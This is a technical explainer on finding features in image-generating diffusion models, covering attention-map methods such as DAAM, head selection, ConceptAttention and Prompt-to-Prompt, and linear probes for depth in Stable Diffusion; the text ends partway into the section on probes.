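# Attention maps, probes and sparse autoencoders as ways of finding features in image-generating diffusion models

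## What happens inside an image generator, and what counts as a feature?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Many text-to-image generators that researchers can download and inspect work this way, including the Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image families. Such a network trains on noisy pictures and captions, usually without depth maps or object outlines. Its pictures nevertheless show objects at plausible distances and in more or less consistent light, so researchers want to know which properties of an image the network represents internally, and where. They use three main methods. They can read the network's attention maps, which record how much weight the network gives each word of the prompt at each part of the image. They can train a small model, called a probe, to predict a labelled property from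 the network's internal numbers. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits those numbers into thousands of candidate features without using labels.

### From a prompt to a picture

Given the prompt "a white goat in front of a red barn", a latent diffusion model first uses a text encoder to convert it into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced latent diffusion models in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Developers normally use an already trained encoder and leave it unchanged. Stable Diffusion 3 uses the language model T5 and two versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, according to *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025). Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 takes its token vectors from T5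 alone. Newer generators tend to use a model that processes both language and images, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which Qwen-Image-2.0 uses (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One shrinks an image to a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), and the other, the decoder, restores the image from that grid. To generate an image, the program fills a latent with random noise and the diffusion network removes the noise. The decoder turns the latent into pixels only at the end, in a single pass. Some diffusion models skip the latent. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these, DeepFloyd IF, which produces an image directly in pixels and then enlarges it in two further stages.

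To train the diffusion network, developers mix clean latents with noise and have the network estimate what they mixed in. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, used a particularly simple recipe called rectified flow:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean latent, $\varepsilon$ is pure noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity $v = \varepsilon - x_0$, which points in a straight line from picture to noise. (Rombach and colleagues had their network predict $\varepsilon$ instead.) Generation starts at $t = 1$, and each denoising step moves the latent a short distance against the predicted velocity. Since $z_t - t\,v = x_0$, every step also implies a guess at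 the finished picture. At $t = 1$ the latent is pure noise, so the best guess is an average over everything that fits the prompt. The goat and barn take shape over later steps. The number of steps varies widely. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, ran FLUX.1 with 28, while SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, takes between one and four.

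Many generators also use classifier-free guidance. At each step they run the network twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues found in *One-Step is Enough* (2024) that the same change to the network's internal numbers tends to cancel out when made in both passes, so researchers who alter those numbers have to treat the two passes separately.

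### Two network designs

The network treats the latent as a grid of patches, each representing a small square of the image. At every layer and every denoising step, it computes one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each patch. The two common designs differ mainly in how they pass information from the prompt to the patches.

The older design, the U-Net, shrinks the grid in several stages and then enlarges it again. Some of its stages contain transformer blocks, which have three kinds of layer. In self-attention, patches exchange information. In cross-attention, patches take in information from the words, whose vectors stay the same throughout the U-Net. The third kind of layer is a small network that processes each patch separately. SDXL Turbo has 11 such blocks, and the four that Surkov and colleagues studied work on a grid of only 16 by 16 patches.

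The diffusion transformer does not shrink and enlarge the grid, but sends it at one size through a stack of similar blocks. Earlier versions mostly kept cross-attention, according to *TIDE* (2026), a paper on attention in these networks. Esser and colleagues replaced it in their multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT, which cuts the latent into squares of 2 by 2 positions, puts the resulting patch vectors into one sequence with the word vectors, and lets every element of the sequence attend to every other. Words and patches have separate weights and interact only in the attention step. Alibaba's image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 has 60 such blocks, and *AttnRouter* (2026) counts 4,096 patches for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels.

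Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion XL and Google's Imagen are U-Nets. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1, Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0 are MM-DiTs, a design that *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) treats as the norm for modern generators. FLUX 3, which Black Forest Labs released in July 2026, is also a diffusion transformer, according to Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview*. Some current generators are not diffusion models. One is Infinity-2B, which Li and colleagues included for comparison and which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. Much of the work on features dates from the U-Net years or still uses U-Nets, and its results may not carry over to the newer networks.

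### Queries, keys and values

Attention is a weighted lookup. The network multiplies each patch's activation by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies each word vector by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value. How well a query matches a key determines how much of that word's value the patch receives. With $N$ patches, $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

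$Q$ has the shape $N \times d$, while $K$ and $V$ are both $n \times d$, so $A$ is an $N \times n$ table and the output is $N \times d$, with one vector for each patch. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, if a patch on the goat's flank has scaled scores of 2 for "goat", 1 for "white" and 0 for "barn", and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The patch's output is the sum of the three words' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

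The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ at patch $i$. Column $j$, laid out as a grid, is the attention map for that word. Each attention layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, so a word like "goat" has many maps. The layer then joins the heads' outputs and passes them through one more linear layer, as Hertz, Mokady and colleagues explain in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022). The goat-shaped blob that papers usually print is an average over heads, and often over layers and steps too.

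In an MM-DiT, the same formula applies to the joined sequence, with $K = [K_{\text{text}}; K_{\text{image}}]$ and $V = [V_{\text{text}}; V_{\text{image}}]$, so $A$ grows to $(n+N) \times (n+N)$. Each patch now spreads its weight over the image patches as well as the words, and its weights on the words no longer sum to one. Words also have their own queries, through which they take in image content. The vector for "goat" in a late block therefore depends on the half-finished picture as well as on the text encoder's vector for "goat".

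### The residual stream and the denoising step

No block computes a patch's activation afresh. It adds an update to what is already there. Surkov and colleagues write this for the transformer blocks of SDXL Turbo as

$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + T(D^{\text{in}}, c)_{ij}$$

where $i,j$ is the position of the patch, $c$ the prompt and $T$ the work of the block. The running total $D$ is the residual stream. A researcher can study either the total or the update, and the choice matters when comparing results: Surkov and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on the updates, whereas Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, took the running total after a chosen block. In the two-stream blocks of an MM-DiT, words have a residual stream too, separate from that of the patches.

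An activation also depends on the denoising step, partly because the latent changes from nearly pure noise at the start to nearly a picture at the end. The network also receives the value of $t$ directly. Stable Diffusion 1 adds a vector for it inside the U-Net, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes, and Stable Diffusion 3 uses it to shift and rescale the activations in every block. The same patch of the same goat can therefore produce quite different vectors at step 2 and step 25. Xu and colleagues had to measure the typical size of an activation separately for each step before they could decide how large a change to make. Attention also changes between steps. In FLUX.1, Li and colleagues found that the positions drawing the most attention overlapped by 79% between neighbouring steps, but by only 61% across a whole stage of generation. A direction that tracks some property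 at one step may not track it at another, so researchers have to check each case.

### Why a direction and not a neuron

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, which here means one entry of the activation vector. In practice, single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. A neuron that is high on goats might also be high on lace curtains and the left edge of the frame.

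The usual explanation is superposition. There are far more visual properties than entries in an activation, but only a few are present in any one patch, so a network can represent each property as its own direction in activation space and let the directions overlap slightly. The activations that Surkov and colleagues worked with have 1,280 entries. Two random directions in a space that size are nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so thousands of directions fit with little interference. Each neuron overlaps slightly with many of these directions and responds a little to each, which produces the mixture that researchers see.

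The working definition of a feature is a property of the image tied to a direction in activation space. The length of a patch's activation along that direction gives the strength of the property at that patch. An activation $h$ is approximately a sum $\sum_k s_k f_k$, where the $f_k$ are the directions and most of the strengths $s_k$ are zero. A sparse autoencoder fits this formula by learning a dictionary of directions, and each direction counts as one feature even if no one can say what it represents.

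The definition assumes that each feature is a single direction. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, and if a network represented it as a circle, no single direction would capture it. It is not clear how often this happens in image generators, but most of the methods in use would miss such a property or split it into parts.

### Encoded, localised, used

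The depth of the scene is the distance of each part from the camera. Here the goat is near and the barn is far. The claim that a generator "knows" this may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

Depth is encoded if a probe can predict it from the activations. To test this, a researcher would collect activations from many generated images, fit the probe to predict the depth of each patch, and check its predictions on images not used in the fitting.

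Depth is localised if the prediction works from some patches or layers but fails, or is much worse, from others. The residual stream makes this harder to judge. If block 10 adds information about depth, the stream may carry it through all the later blocks, and a probe will then find it at block 40 even though block 40 didn't compute it.

The unaltered model uses depth if its later computation depends on that encoded information to produce the image, for instance to draw the goat large and have it cover part of the barn door. A successful probe does not establish this. The lower part of a picture is usually nearer to the camera, so a probe could predict depth fairly well from a patch's height in the frame. Even if the model does encode depth, later layers might not use it, and the goat's size could come from something else.

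To test whether the model uses the depth direction, researchers can change the activations along it, which is called steering, and see whether the picture changes. Xu and colleagues start from the observation that interpreting a feature does not show that it can control generation. Even if steering changes the picture, the model may not normally use that direction. A strong push can produce an out-of-distribution activation, unlike any that arises when the model runs undisturbed, and the picture may then change for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

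### Measures that recur

- Dice overlap compares two regions, such as a thresholded attention map and the true outline of the goat: twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).
- RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true values; lower is better.
- Explained variance is the share of the variation in a set of activations that a reconstruction preserves, with 1 for a perfect copy.
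- CLIP similarity is the cosine between the vector that CLIP assigns to an image and the one it assigns to a text (or to a second image); higher means a closer match in content.
- LPIPS is a distance between two images, computed from their activations in a separate vision network; 0 means no difference.

Studies of steering, such as that of Surkov and colleagues, often report the last two together, since a good edit should move the image towards the new description and leave the rest unchanged. CLIP similarity is the weaker measure. Trusca and colleagues point out that it handles counting poorly and often fails to capture which attribute belongs to which object, so a picture of a red goat in front of a white barn could score nearly as well as one that matches the prompt.

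## How are features read off attention maps, and what do the maps leave out?

Attention maps take the least extra computation of the places to look for features, because the network already produces them. To find where a generator drew a goat, a researcher can save the weights that the image patches gave to the word "goat" during generation and overlay them on the picture. This requires no training or labels. The difficulty is that there are many maps and they differ from one another. Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a 50-step run produces 6,400 maps for a single word.

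### Adding up the maps for one word

The best-known way to combine attention maps is diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), which Tang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *What the DAAM* (2022). They wanted to know which parts of a picture each word influences most, and they considered the two usual approaches before turning to attention. Computing how the output changes with the input (its gradient) would have needed a separate backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step. They also considered altering the input slightly and observing the output, but in pilot runs even small alterations produced quite different pictures.

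DAAM therefore starts from the weights. While Stable Diffusion 2.0 generates an image in 30 steps, the program saves the map for the chosen word from every head, layer and step. The maps come in several sizes, since the U-Net shrinks and enlarges its grid, so the program scales each one up to the size of the image by smooth interpolation. Then it adds them:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i,j,\ell} \tilde F^{(i)}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]$$

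Here $k$ is the word, $i$ the layer, $t_j$ the denoising step, $\ell$ the head, and $\tilde F$ an enlarged map. The sum is a heat map. To turn it into a definite region, DAAM keeps the pixels that reach a fraction $\tau$ of the map's own maximum:

$$D_k[x,y] \;\ge\; \tau \max_{x',y'} D_k[x',y']$$

With $\tau = 0.4$, a pixel counts as part of the goat if its total is at least 40% of the highest total for "goat". The cut-off is relative to each word's peak, so every word gets a region, even a comma. Tang and colleagues print a map for a comma and warn that its absolute values are weak. Rescaling the heat map hides this weakness.

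To check the regions against real objects, they generated 200 pictures, and two annotators outlined by hand the visible objects that countable nouns in the prompts referred to. Half the prompts were captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For the other half, they swapped nouns at random to get scenes that the model had probably not met in training. The score was the mean intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is stricter than Dice overlap. For a single pair of regions, an IoU of 64.8% is a Dice overlap of about 79%.

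At $\tau = 0.4$, DAAM scored 64.8% on the ordinary captions when the test included only the 80 object types that COCO labels, and 60.7% on all nouns. Three networks trained on COCO's outlines scored 81 to 84% on the 80 types but only 31 to 33% on all nouns, since they have no category for the rest. CLIPSeg, which was trained on outlines but accepts any phrase, beat DAAM on both tests, with 78.6% and 71.6%. STEGO, the better of two methods trained without labels, scored 35.8% on the 80 types and 53.6% on all nouns, though DAAM had the advantage of being given the nouns to look for. On the shuffled captions, DAAM scored 60.8% on the 80 types and 58.3% on all nouns. These results are now mostly of historical interest because they concern a 2022 U-Net, but they showed that summed weights follow object outlines fairly well, even though nobody had trained the model to draw outlines.

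Object outlines can't be used to check the map for a word like "running", so Tang and colleagues also had fifty people rate maps for 2,800 words on a five-point scale, with three raters for each map. The raters scored maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good", and those for adverbs and numerals closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues concede that several different maps could look right for the same word, and claim only that DAAM's maps are plausible.

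A word's heat map is also less specific to that word than it looks when viewed alone. Tang and colleagues compared the regions of unrelated words in the same prompt and found a mean IoU of 47.5%, so a good part of a typical region is shared by many words. Adjectives' regions spread further than those of the nouns they describe. On average, 78% of the noun's region lay inside the adjective's, but only 62% of the adjective's lay inside the noun's.

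Overlap between the regions for two words can sometimes help predict when a picture will be wrong. In 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew both things 52% of the time when they were of the same kind and 61% of the time when they were not. The regions of same-kind pairs overlapped about twice as much (46.7% against 22.9%). At most 36% of the pictures were correct when the two regions were nearly identical, compared with more than 70% when they were separate. A researcher could use overlap to flag likely failures, but these results don't show whether it causes the failures or results from them. If the model draws only one animal for two words, both maps will land on that animal.

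### Which heads to count

DAAM weights every head equally. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) asked whether individual heads respond more to some kinds of content than to others. They used a language model to list 34 visual concepts, such as animals, materials and colours, with ten words for each, then generated 2,100 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from prompts unrelated to the list.

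At each head and each of the 50 steps, the program draws one word for every concept and converts it to a key with that head's matrix. It then computes how each patch's attention would split across the 34 words. The concept whose word has the highest average weight across the image gains one point for that head. Over the whole run, the program assigns 105,000 points per head. A concept's head relevance vector is the list of its points at all 128 heads, rescaled to sum to 128.

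Counting winners avoids the problem that some heads produce larger scores than others. But a narrow win counts as much as a clear one, and every head has a winning concept even if none of the 34 suits it.

To test the vectors, Park and colleagues weakened heads one after another, multiplying their maps for the meaningful words of the prompt by −2. When the prompt asked for a copper object, the copper look disappeared after they weakened the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, it lasted until they had weakened 71. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they weakened the most relevant first, but lasted until 711 when they weakened the least relevant first. CLIP similarity scores, over 30 to 150 images per point, also fell faster when the most relevant heads came first. Softmax never produces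 a negative weight, so the factor of −2 creates out-of-distribution activations. But both orders use the same factor, so the difference between them is good evidence that the heads are not interchangeable.

The same group then applied the vectors to DAAM in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026). They averaged the maps from only the 30 of 128 heads most relevant to animals. They generated 100 pictures from prompts like "photo of a zebra", using ten seeds for each of ten animals, and used outlines from Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation tool, as the ground truth. The mean IoU, in per cent, was as follows.

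| Heads in the average | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9 | 75.4 | 62.6 |
| 20 most relevant | 74.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| 30 most relevant | 77.0 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7 | 74.1 | 63.2 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

With 30 heads, the method beats DAAM by 2.3 points at the best threshold, but this gain depends on the number of heads. With 20 heads it does worse than DAAM at every threshold, and with 40 it does worse at 0.4. Park and colleagues chose 30 because it scored best on these same 100 pictures, so some of the gain may be due to chance. The 16-point gap between the most and least relevant heads is better evidence that the ranking is meaningful. Even the least relevant heads reach 61.7%, so information about an animal's outline is not confined to a few specialised heads.

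Selecting heads may be more useful for diagnosis than for outlining objects. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" summed over all heads covered both, while the map from the 30 animal heads highlighted the rodent and the map from the 30 electronics heads highlighted the device. This is only one picture, but it shows that DAAM's sum can blend two maps for a single word that are worth separating.

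### Reading the outputs of attention instead

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) developed *ConceptAttention*, a method for diffusion transformers, and tested it on the fast version of FLUX.1. It makes its maps from the outputs of the attention layers and doesn't use the attention weights.

The user lists some single-word concepts, for example "goat", "barn" and "sky", which need not occur in the prompt. The text encoder turns each into a vector, and these vectors travel through the network beside the prompt, processed by the same matrices that the network applies to prompt words. In each attention layer the concepts take in information from the patches and from each other. The patches and the prompt ignore the concepts, so the picture comes out exactly as it would have without them. At each layer the program then takes the output vectors $o_x$ of the patches and $o_c$ of the concepts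 and compares them:

$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \mathrm{softmax}(o_x\, o_c^{\top})$$

Each patch's scores for the listed concepts add up to one, with higher scores for concepts whose outputs align better with the patch's output. The final map averages these scores over the last 10 of the 18 layers that have separate streams for words and patches.

Helbling and colleagues tested ConceptAttention on photographs with known object outlines. On 4,276 ImageNet images, each with one main object, it reached a mean IoU of 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary attention maps from the same network and 64.6% for DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL. Its advantage was larger on 1,449 photographs containing several kinds of object, where each patch had to receive the right label. ConceptAttention scored 51.4% on these, compared with 27.0% for the network's attention maps and 11.0% for DAAM.

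When Helbling and colleagues compared patches and concepts by their value vectors alone, they got only 29.7% on the ImageNet test, so the values by themselves do not explain the result. The score was 34.9% when the concepts attended only to each other, 62.0% when they attended only to the patches, and 71.0% when they attended to both. Helbling and colleagues suspect that attending to each other keeps similar concepts apart.

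Two things limit what this test shows about image generation. First, the program encoded existing photographs, mixed in noise to about the halfway point of the process, where the method worked best, and ran the network on the result. The test therefore measures how well the activations reflect a supplied picture rather than one the network generated. Second, the concept vectors do not affect the patches, so the method compares the patches with something that the unaltered model never computes. A sharp map for "barn" shows that the outputs distinguish the barn from its surroundings, but not that the model uses this distinction later.

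### From weight to influence

The outputs might be a better place to look than the weights because a weight is only half of what a word contributes, and its value vector is the other half. Take again the patch on the goat's flank, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "goat", "white" and "barn" and weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose now that the value vector for "goat" has length 0.1 and the one for "white" has length 3. The two contributions have lengths

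$$0.665 \times 0.1 \approx 0.067 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.245 \times 3 \approx 0.73.$$

"White" adds about eleven times as much to the patch as "goat" does, although the map for "goat" is nearly three times as bright there. The value vectors' lengths are invented, and real ones may differ less. But DAAM's formula doesn't include value vectors, so their lengths can't affect its heat maps.

Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would be a simple but incomplete correction. Word $j$ adds $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the residual stream at patch $i$ through one head, where $W_O$ is that head's share of the layer's final matrix. This vector may be long or short regardless of the length of $v_j$. Contributions from two heads can point in opposite directions and cancel. A contribution may also be tiny compared with the residual stream, or later blocks may not use it.

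The softmax also distorts the maps because it depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three weights as 2, 1 and 0. A patch that matches no word well must still divide a total weight of 1 among the words of the prompt, and the least bad match looks as bright as a good one would. A word's map also depends on the other words in the prompt. Adding a fourth word with a score of 2 at the flank would lower the weight of "goat" there from 0.67 to 0.40, even though "goat" matches the patch as well as before. In an MM-DiT, a word's map can also fade because the patches attend more to each other.

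A third gap is that DAAM only makes maps for tokens in the prompt, so if the prompt doesn't mention the shadow under the goat, the shadow has no map. In a U-Net, researchers can compute a key for a word outside the prompt and compare it with the patches, as Park and colleagues did with their 34 concepts. ConceptAttention does something similar in a transformer. But because the network never received those words, the maps can only show how closely the patches match a word, not how the word contributed to the image. Both methods also still need a word, which makes them poorly suited to a quantity such as the distance from the camera to the barn. A map for "distant" would be a poor substitute for that number, which is one reason researchers train probes on layer activations.

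### The word under the map

Even for words in the prompt, the label on a map can be misleading, because the text encoder mixes information between words before they reach the image network. In "a red car", the vector at the position of "car" also contains information about "red". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with classifiers in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*.

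They generated 2,000 pictures from prompts like "a red car", using ten colours and 200 seeds, and another 2,000 from prompts like "a horse standing in the park", using ten animals. From each picture they saved the attention maps of all 16 layers, averaged over the steps, and trained a small two-layer network on each layer's maps to name the colour or the animal. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

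The classifiers identified the animal from the map for its name in about 94% of cases, averaged over all layers. They identified the colour from the map for the colour word in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the colour and the type of prompt. They also identified the colour from the map for "car" about 32% of the time, and from the map for "a" about 12% of the time. Word order probably explains the difference between "car" and "a", because CLIP's text encoder lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, and "car" comes after the colour word while "a" comes before it. The evidence for "car" is weak, however, because the reported accuracies move in steps such as a sixth or an eighth, which implies between five and a dozen test maps for each colour.

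Liu and colleagues conclude that a cross-attention map contains features of its word as well as weights. The classifiers show that a map encodes which word it belongs to, but they may be relying on simple cues. A horse and a giraffe, for example, have different silhouettes. Colour words have different keys, and if one colour's key matches patches poorly in general, its map will be fainter everywhere. A classifier could learn this without any information about where the colour is. Liu and colleagues report in their supplement that accuracy fell to around 50% when they trained classifiers on cars and tested them on other objects, so much of what the classifiers had learned was specific to cars. Unlike a classifier, the attention layer uses a map only to weight the values.

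By contrast, classifiers trained on the self-attention maps identified the animal about 40% of the time and the colour about 13% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the self-attention maps hold shapes and layout, which help identify animals but not colours.

### Changing the maps

If the maps matter for the picture, changing them should change it. Hertz and colleagues changed them in Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method built on Google's Imagen. The method runs two prompts side by side from the same noise, say "lemon cake" and "pumpkin cake". At each step, it overwrites the second run's attention maps with those of the first but keeps the second run's value vectors. This produces a pumpkin cake with the shape, position and background of the lemon cake. Without the overwriting, the same noise and the new prompt produce a cake with quite a different shape.

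The method also works for part of a prompt. If only the map for "butterfly" is carried over, the butterfly stays and everything around it changes. A user can also multiply the map of one word by a factor between −2 and 2, to make a ball more or less fluffy or put more or less snow on a mountain. Park and colleagues refined this by giving each head its own factor. To get "lavender" as a colour, they raised the factors for heads relevant to colour and lowered those for heads relevant to plants. Over ten ambiguous prompts, people judged that 15.9% of pictures showed the wrong meaning of the word, down from 63.0%.

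These edits separate the two factors in $AV$ better than reading maps could. In the cake example, the layout came from the weights and the pumpkin from the values. A map may therefore be decent evidence of where the model places something but very little evidence of what it places there.

Tang and colleagues fixed all the cross-attention maps to those from the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey or wooden. They attributed this to the adjective's overly broad map, which covers much of the shed. But "shed" comes after the adjective in the prompt, so its own vector may also have carried some of "wooden" into the picture. Because every map was held fixed, the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

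Liu and colleagues dispute how much cross-attention maps affect layout. In Stable Diffusion, they found that overwriting these maps in every layer often spoiled the edit. For example, a dog would not fully turn into a rabbit, and a black car would not turn coral. They also report that when they overwrote only the cross-attention maps, the new picture lost the structure of the old one. By contrast, overwriting the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14, for 40 to 80% of the steps, kept the structure and still allowed the edit.

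The two groups used different models. Layout may depend on different layers in Imagen, because its diffusion network works on pixels and some of its layers attend to patches and words together. Both groups also rely largely on example pictures for this point, so the safer conclusion is that attention weights of some kind affect layout in both models. In Stable Diffusion, the attention map for "goat" may follow a layout that the self-attention layers maintain.

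Hertz and colleagues also found that an image's composition settles in the early steps. When they changed "car" to "bicycle" in a prompt, or the reverse, and overwrote the new maps with the original ones at every step, the new object kept the old one's shape. They therefore let users stop overwriting the maps partway through. T-GATE, a 2024 method for faster generation, also relies on composition settling early. It computes cross-attention only in the early steps, then reuses the stored outputs for the rest of the run with little loss of quality.

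This is in some tension with DAAM, which sums attention maps over the whole run. Tang and colleagues found that every part of the run, including the late steps, improved their outlines. If a generator can do without fresh attention in the late steps, then late maps can trace an object very well even though the newly computed weights barely change the picture. The segmentation scores measure only how well the maps outline an object, not how much the weights affect the picture.

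Keeping the maps from each step separate recovers some of the information lost when they are summed. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built a tool that displays DAAM's maps step by step for 60 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with 16 seeds. They measure how widely a word's attention spreads using the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the word's total attention that falls on position $i$. In their examples, the maps change a lot in the early steps and only slightly in the last ones. They do not claim that this pattern holds for diffusion transformers.

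### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers who study language had this argument earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied networks that classify texts. They found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of how much each word mattered. In many cases, they also found very different weights that left a network's answer nearly unchanged. If two very different sets of weights lead to nearly the same answer, it is hard to argue that either set is the reason for it.

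Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They mainly objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights constructed afterwards for a single text do not belong to any model that training would produce. They proposed stricter tests, including training whole alternative models, and normally learned weights held up better than Jain and Wallace's results suggested. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation, since a plausible account may not be the only one.

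The complaint that attention maps disagree with other measures also applies to image models, but mostly because evidence is missing. Tang and colleagues gave up on gradients and small changes to the prompt for practical reasons, so they had no independent measure of influence to check DAAM against. Object outlines and human ratings show only that the maps look right, which is plausibility in the sense used in the 2019 dispute.

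Alternative weights exist here too, and for some heads simple algebra proves it. Stable Diffusion 1 pads every prompt to 77 tokens, and on its finest grid each head's value vectors have 40 entries. A change to a patch's 77 weights must meet 40 conditions to leave the patch's output unchanged, and one more to keep the weights summing to one. The weights can therefore change in at least 36 independent directions without affecting the output. All the weights are positive, so small enough changes keep them valid. How different the resulting maps could look is an open question, since the argument guarantees only small changes.

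Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too. No one has shown that training would produce those alternative weights, factors of −2, or maps carried over from another prompt. Image models also provide some evidence that the text classifiers could not, because their output has a layout. When Hertz and colleagues exchanged the maps, the layout visibly followed. That supports a causal role for the weights as a group, at least in Imagen. It does not show that the bright area of one heat map is the part of the picture that the word produced, and Xiao and Legrady warn that users of their tool may take the maps as proof of that.

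## What can a probe find in a generator's activations?

An attention map needs a word to start from, whereas a probe needs labelled examples. To probe for depth, researchers label every patch in a set of generated pictures and fit a linear map from the activations to the labels:

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the patch's activation and $\hat y$ is the predicted depth. The probe learns only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Fitting a separate probe for each layer and denoising step, and testing each one on new pictures, shows which layers depth can be predicted from and how early in the denoising process.

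A linear probe can succeed only if the property varies along some direction in activation space, which fits the working definition of a feature. A larger probe might instead compute a property such as depth from edges and object types. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) describe linear probes as testing whether information is directly accessible, while stronger probes may recover information that the network holds in a less accessible form.

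The direction for reading a property, given by the weights $w$, may differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first equal to depth plus brightness and the second to brightness alone. The best probe for depth has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry removes the brightness. But changing only the depth moves the activation along (1, 0). Steering by adding (1, −1) therefore changes the brightness as well as the depth.

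### Depth in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, the founding study of this kind on a text-to-image model, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the geometry of a scene even though it was trained on images without depth information. They generated 1,000 images with prompts from the LAION-Aesthetics collection, using 15 denoising steps for each. After removing explicit images, corrupted images and images without depth, such as black-and-white comic art, they had 617 left. They used 246 for training and 371 for testing.

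Two existing vision models supplied the labels. TRACER marked the pixels belonging to the most eye-catching object, and MiDaS estimated relative depth at each pixel (strictly, a value proportional to the inverse of distance). Chen and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each of the network's 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps, making 240 probes for each property. Each probe applies the same weights to every patch, and they enlarged the resulting grid of predictions to 512 by 512 pixels to compare it with the labels. The activations have between 320 and 1,280 entries depending on the layer, so the depth probes are very small.

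Chen and colleagues compared the results with two baselines, a copy of the diffusion network with random weights and a self-attention layer in the autoencoder that converts latents to pixels. The autoencoder baseline shows how much of the property can be read from the latent without the diffusion network.

| Source of the activations | Object, Dice at step 5 | Object, Dice at step 15 | Depth, RMSE at step 5 | Depth, RMSE at step 15 |
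|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained diffusion network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Diffusion network with random weights (best score) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The probes were nearly as accurate at denoising step 5 as at the final step. In one example, a probe recovered the outline of the main object at step 2, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. TRACER, a segmentation model, could not find the object in such noisy pictures. In another example, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while the depth estimator MiDaS could not do so from the decoded picture until step 11.

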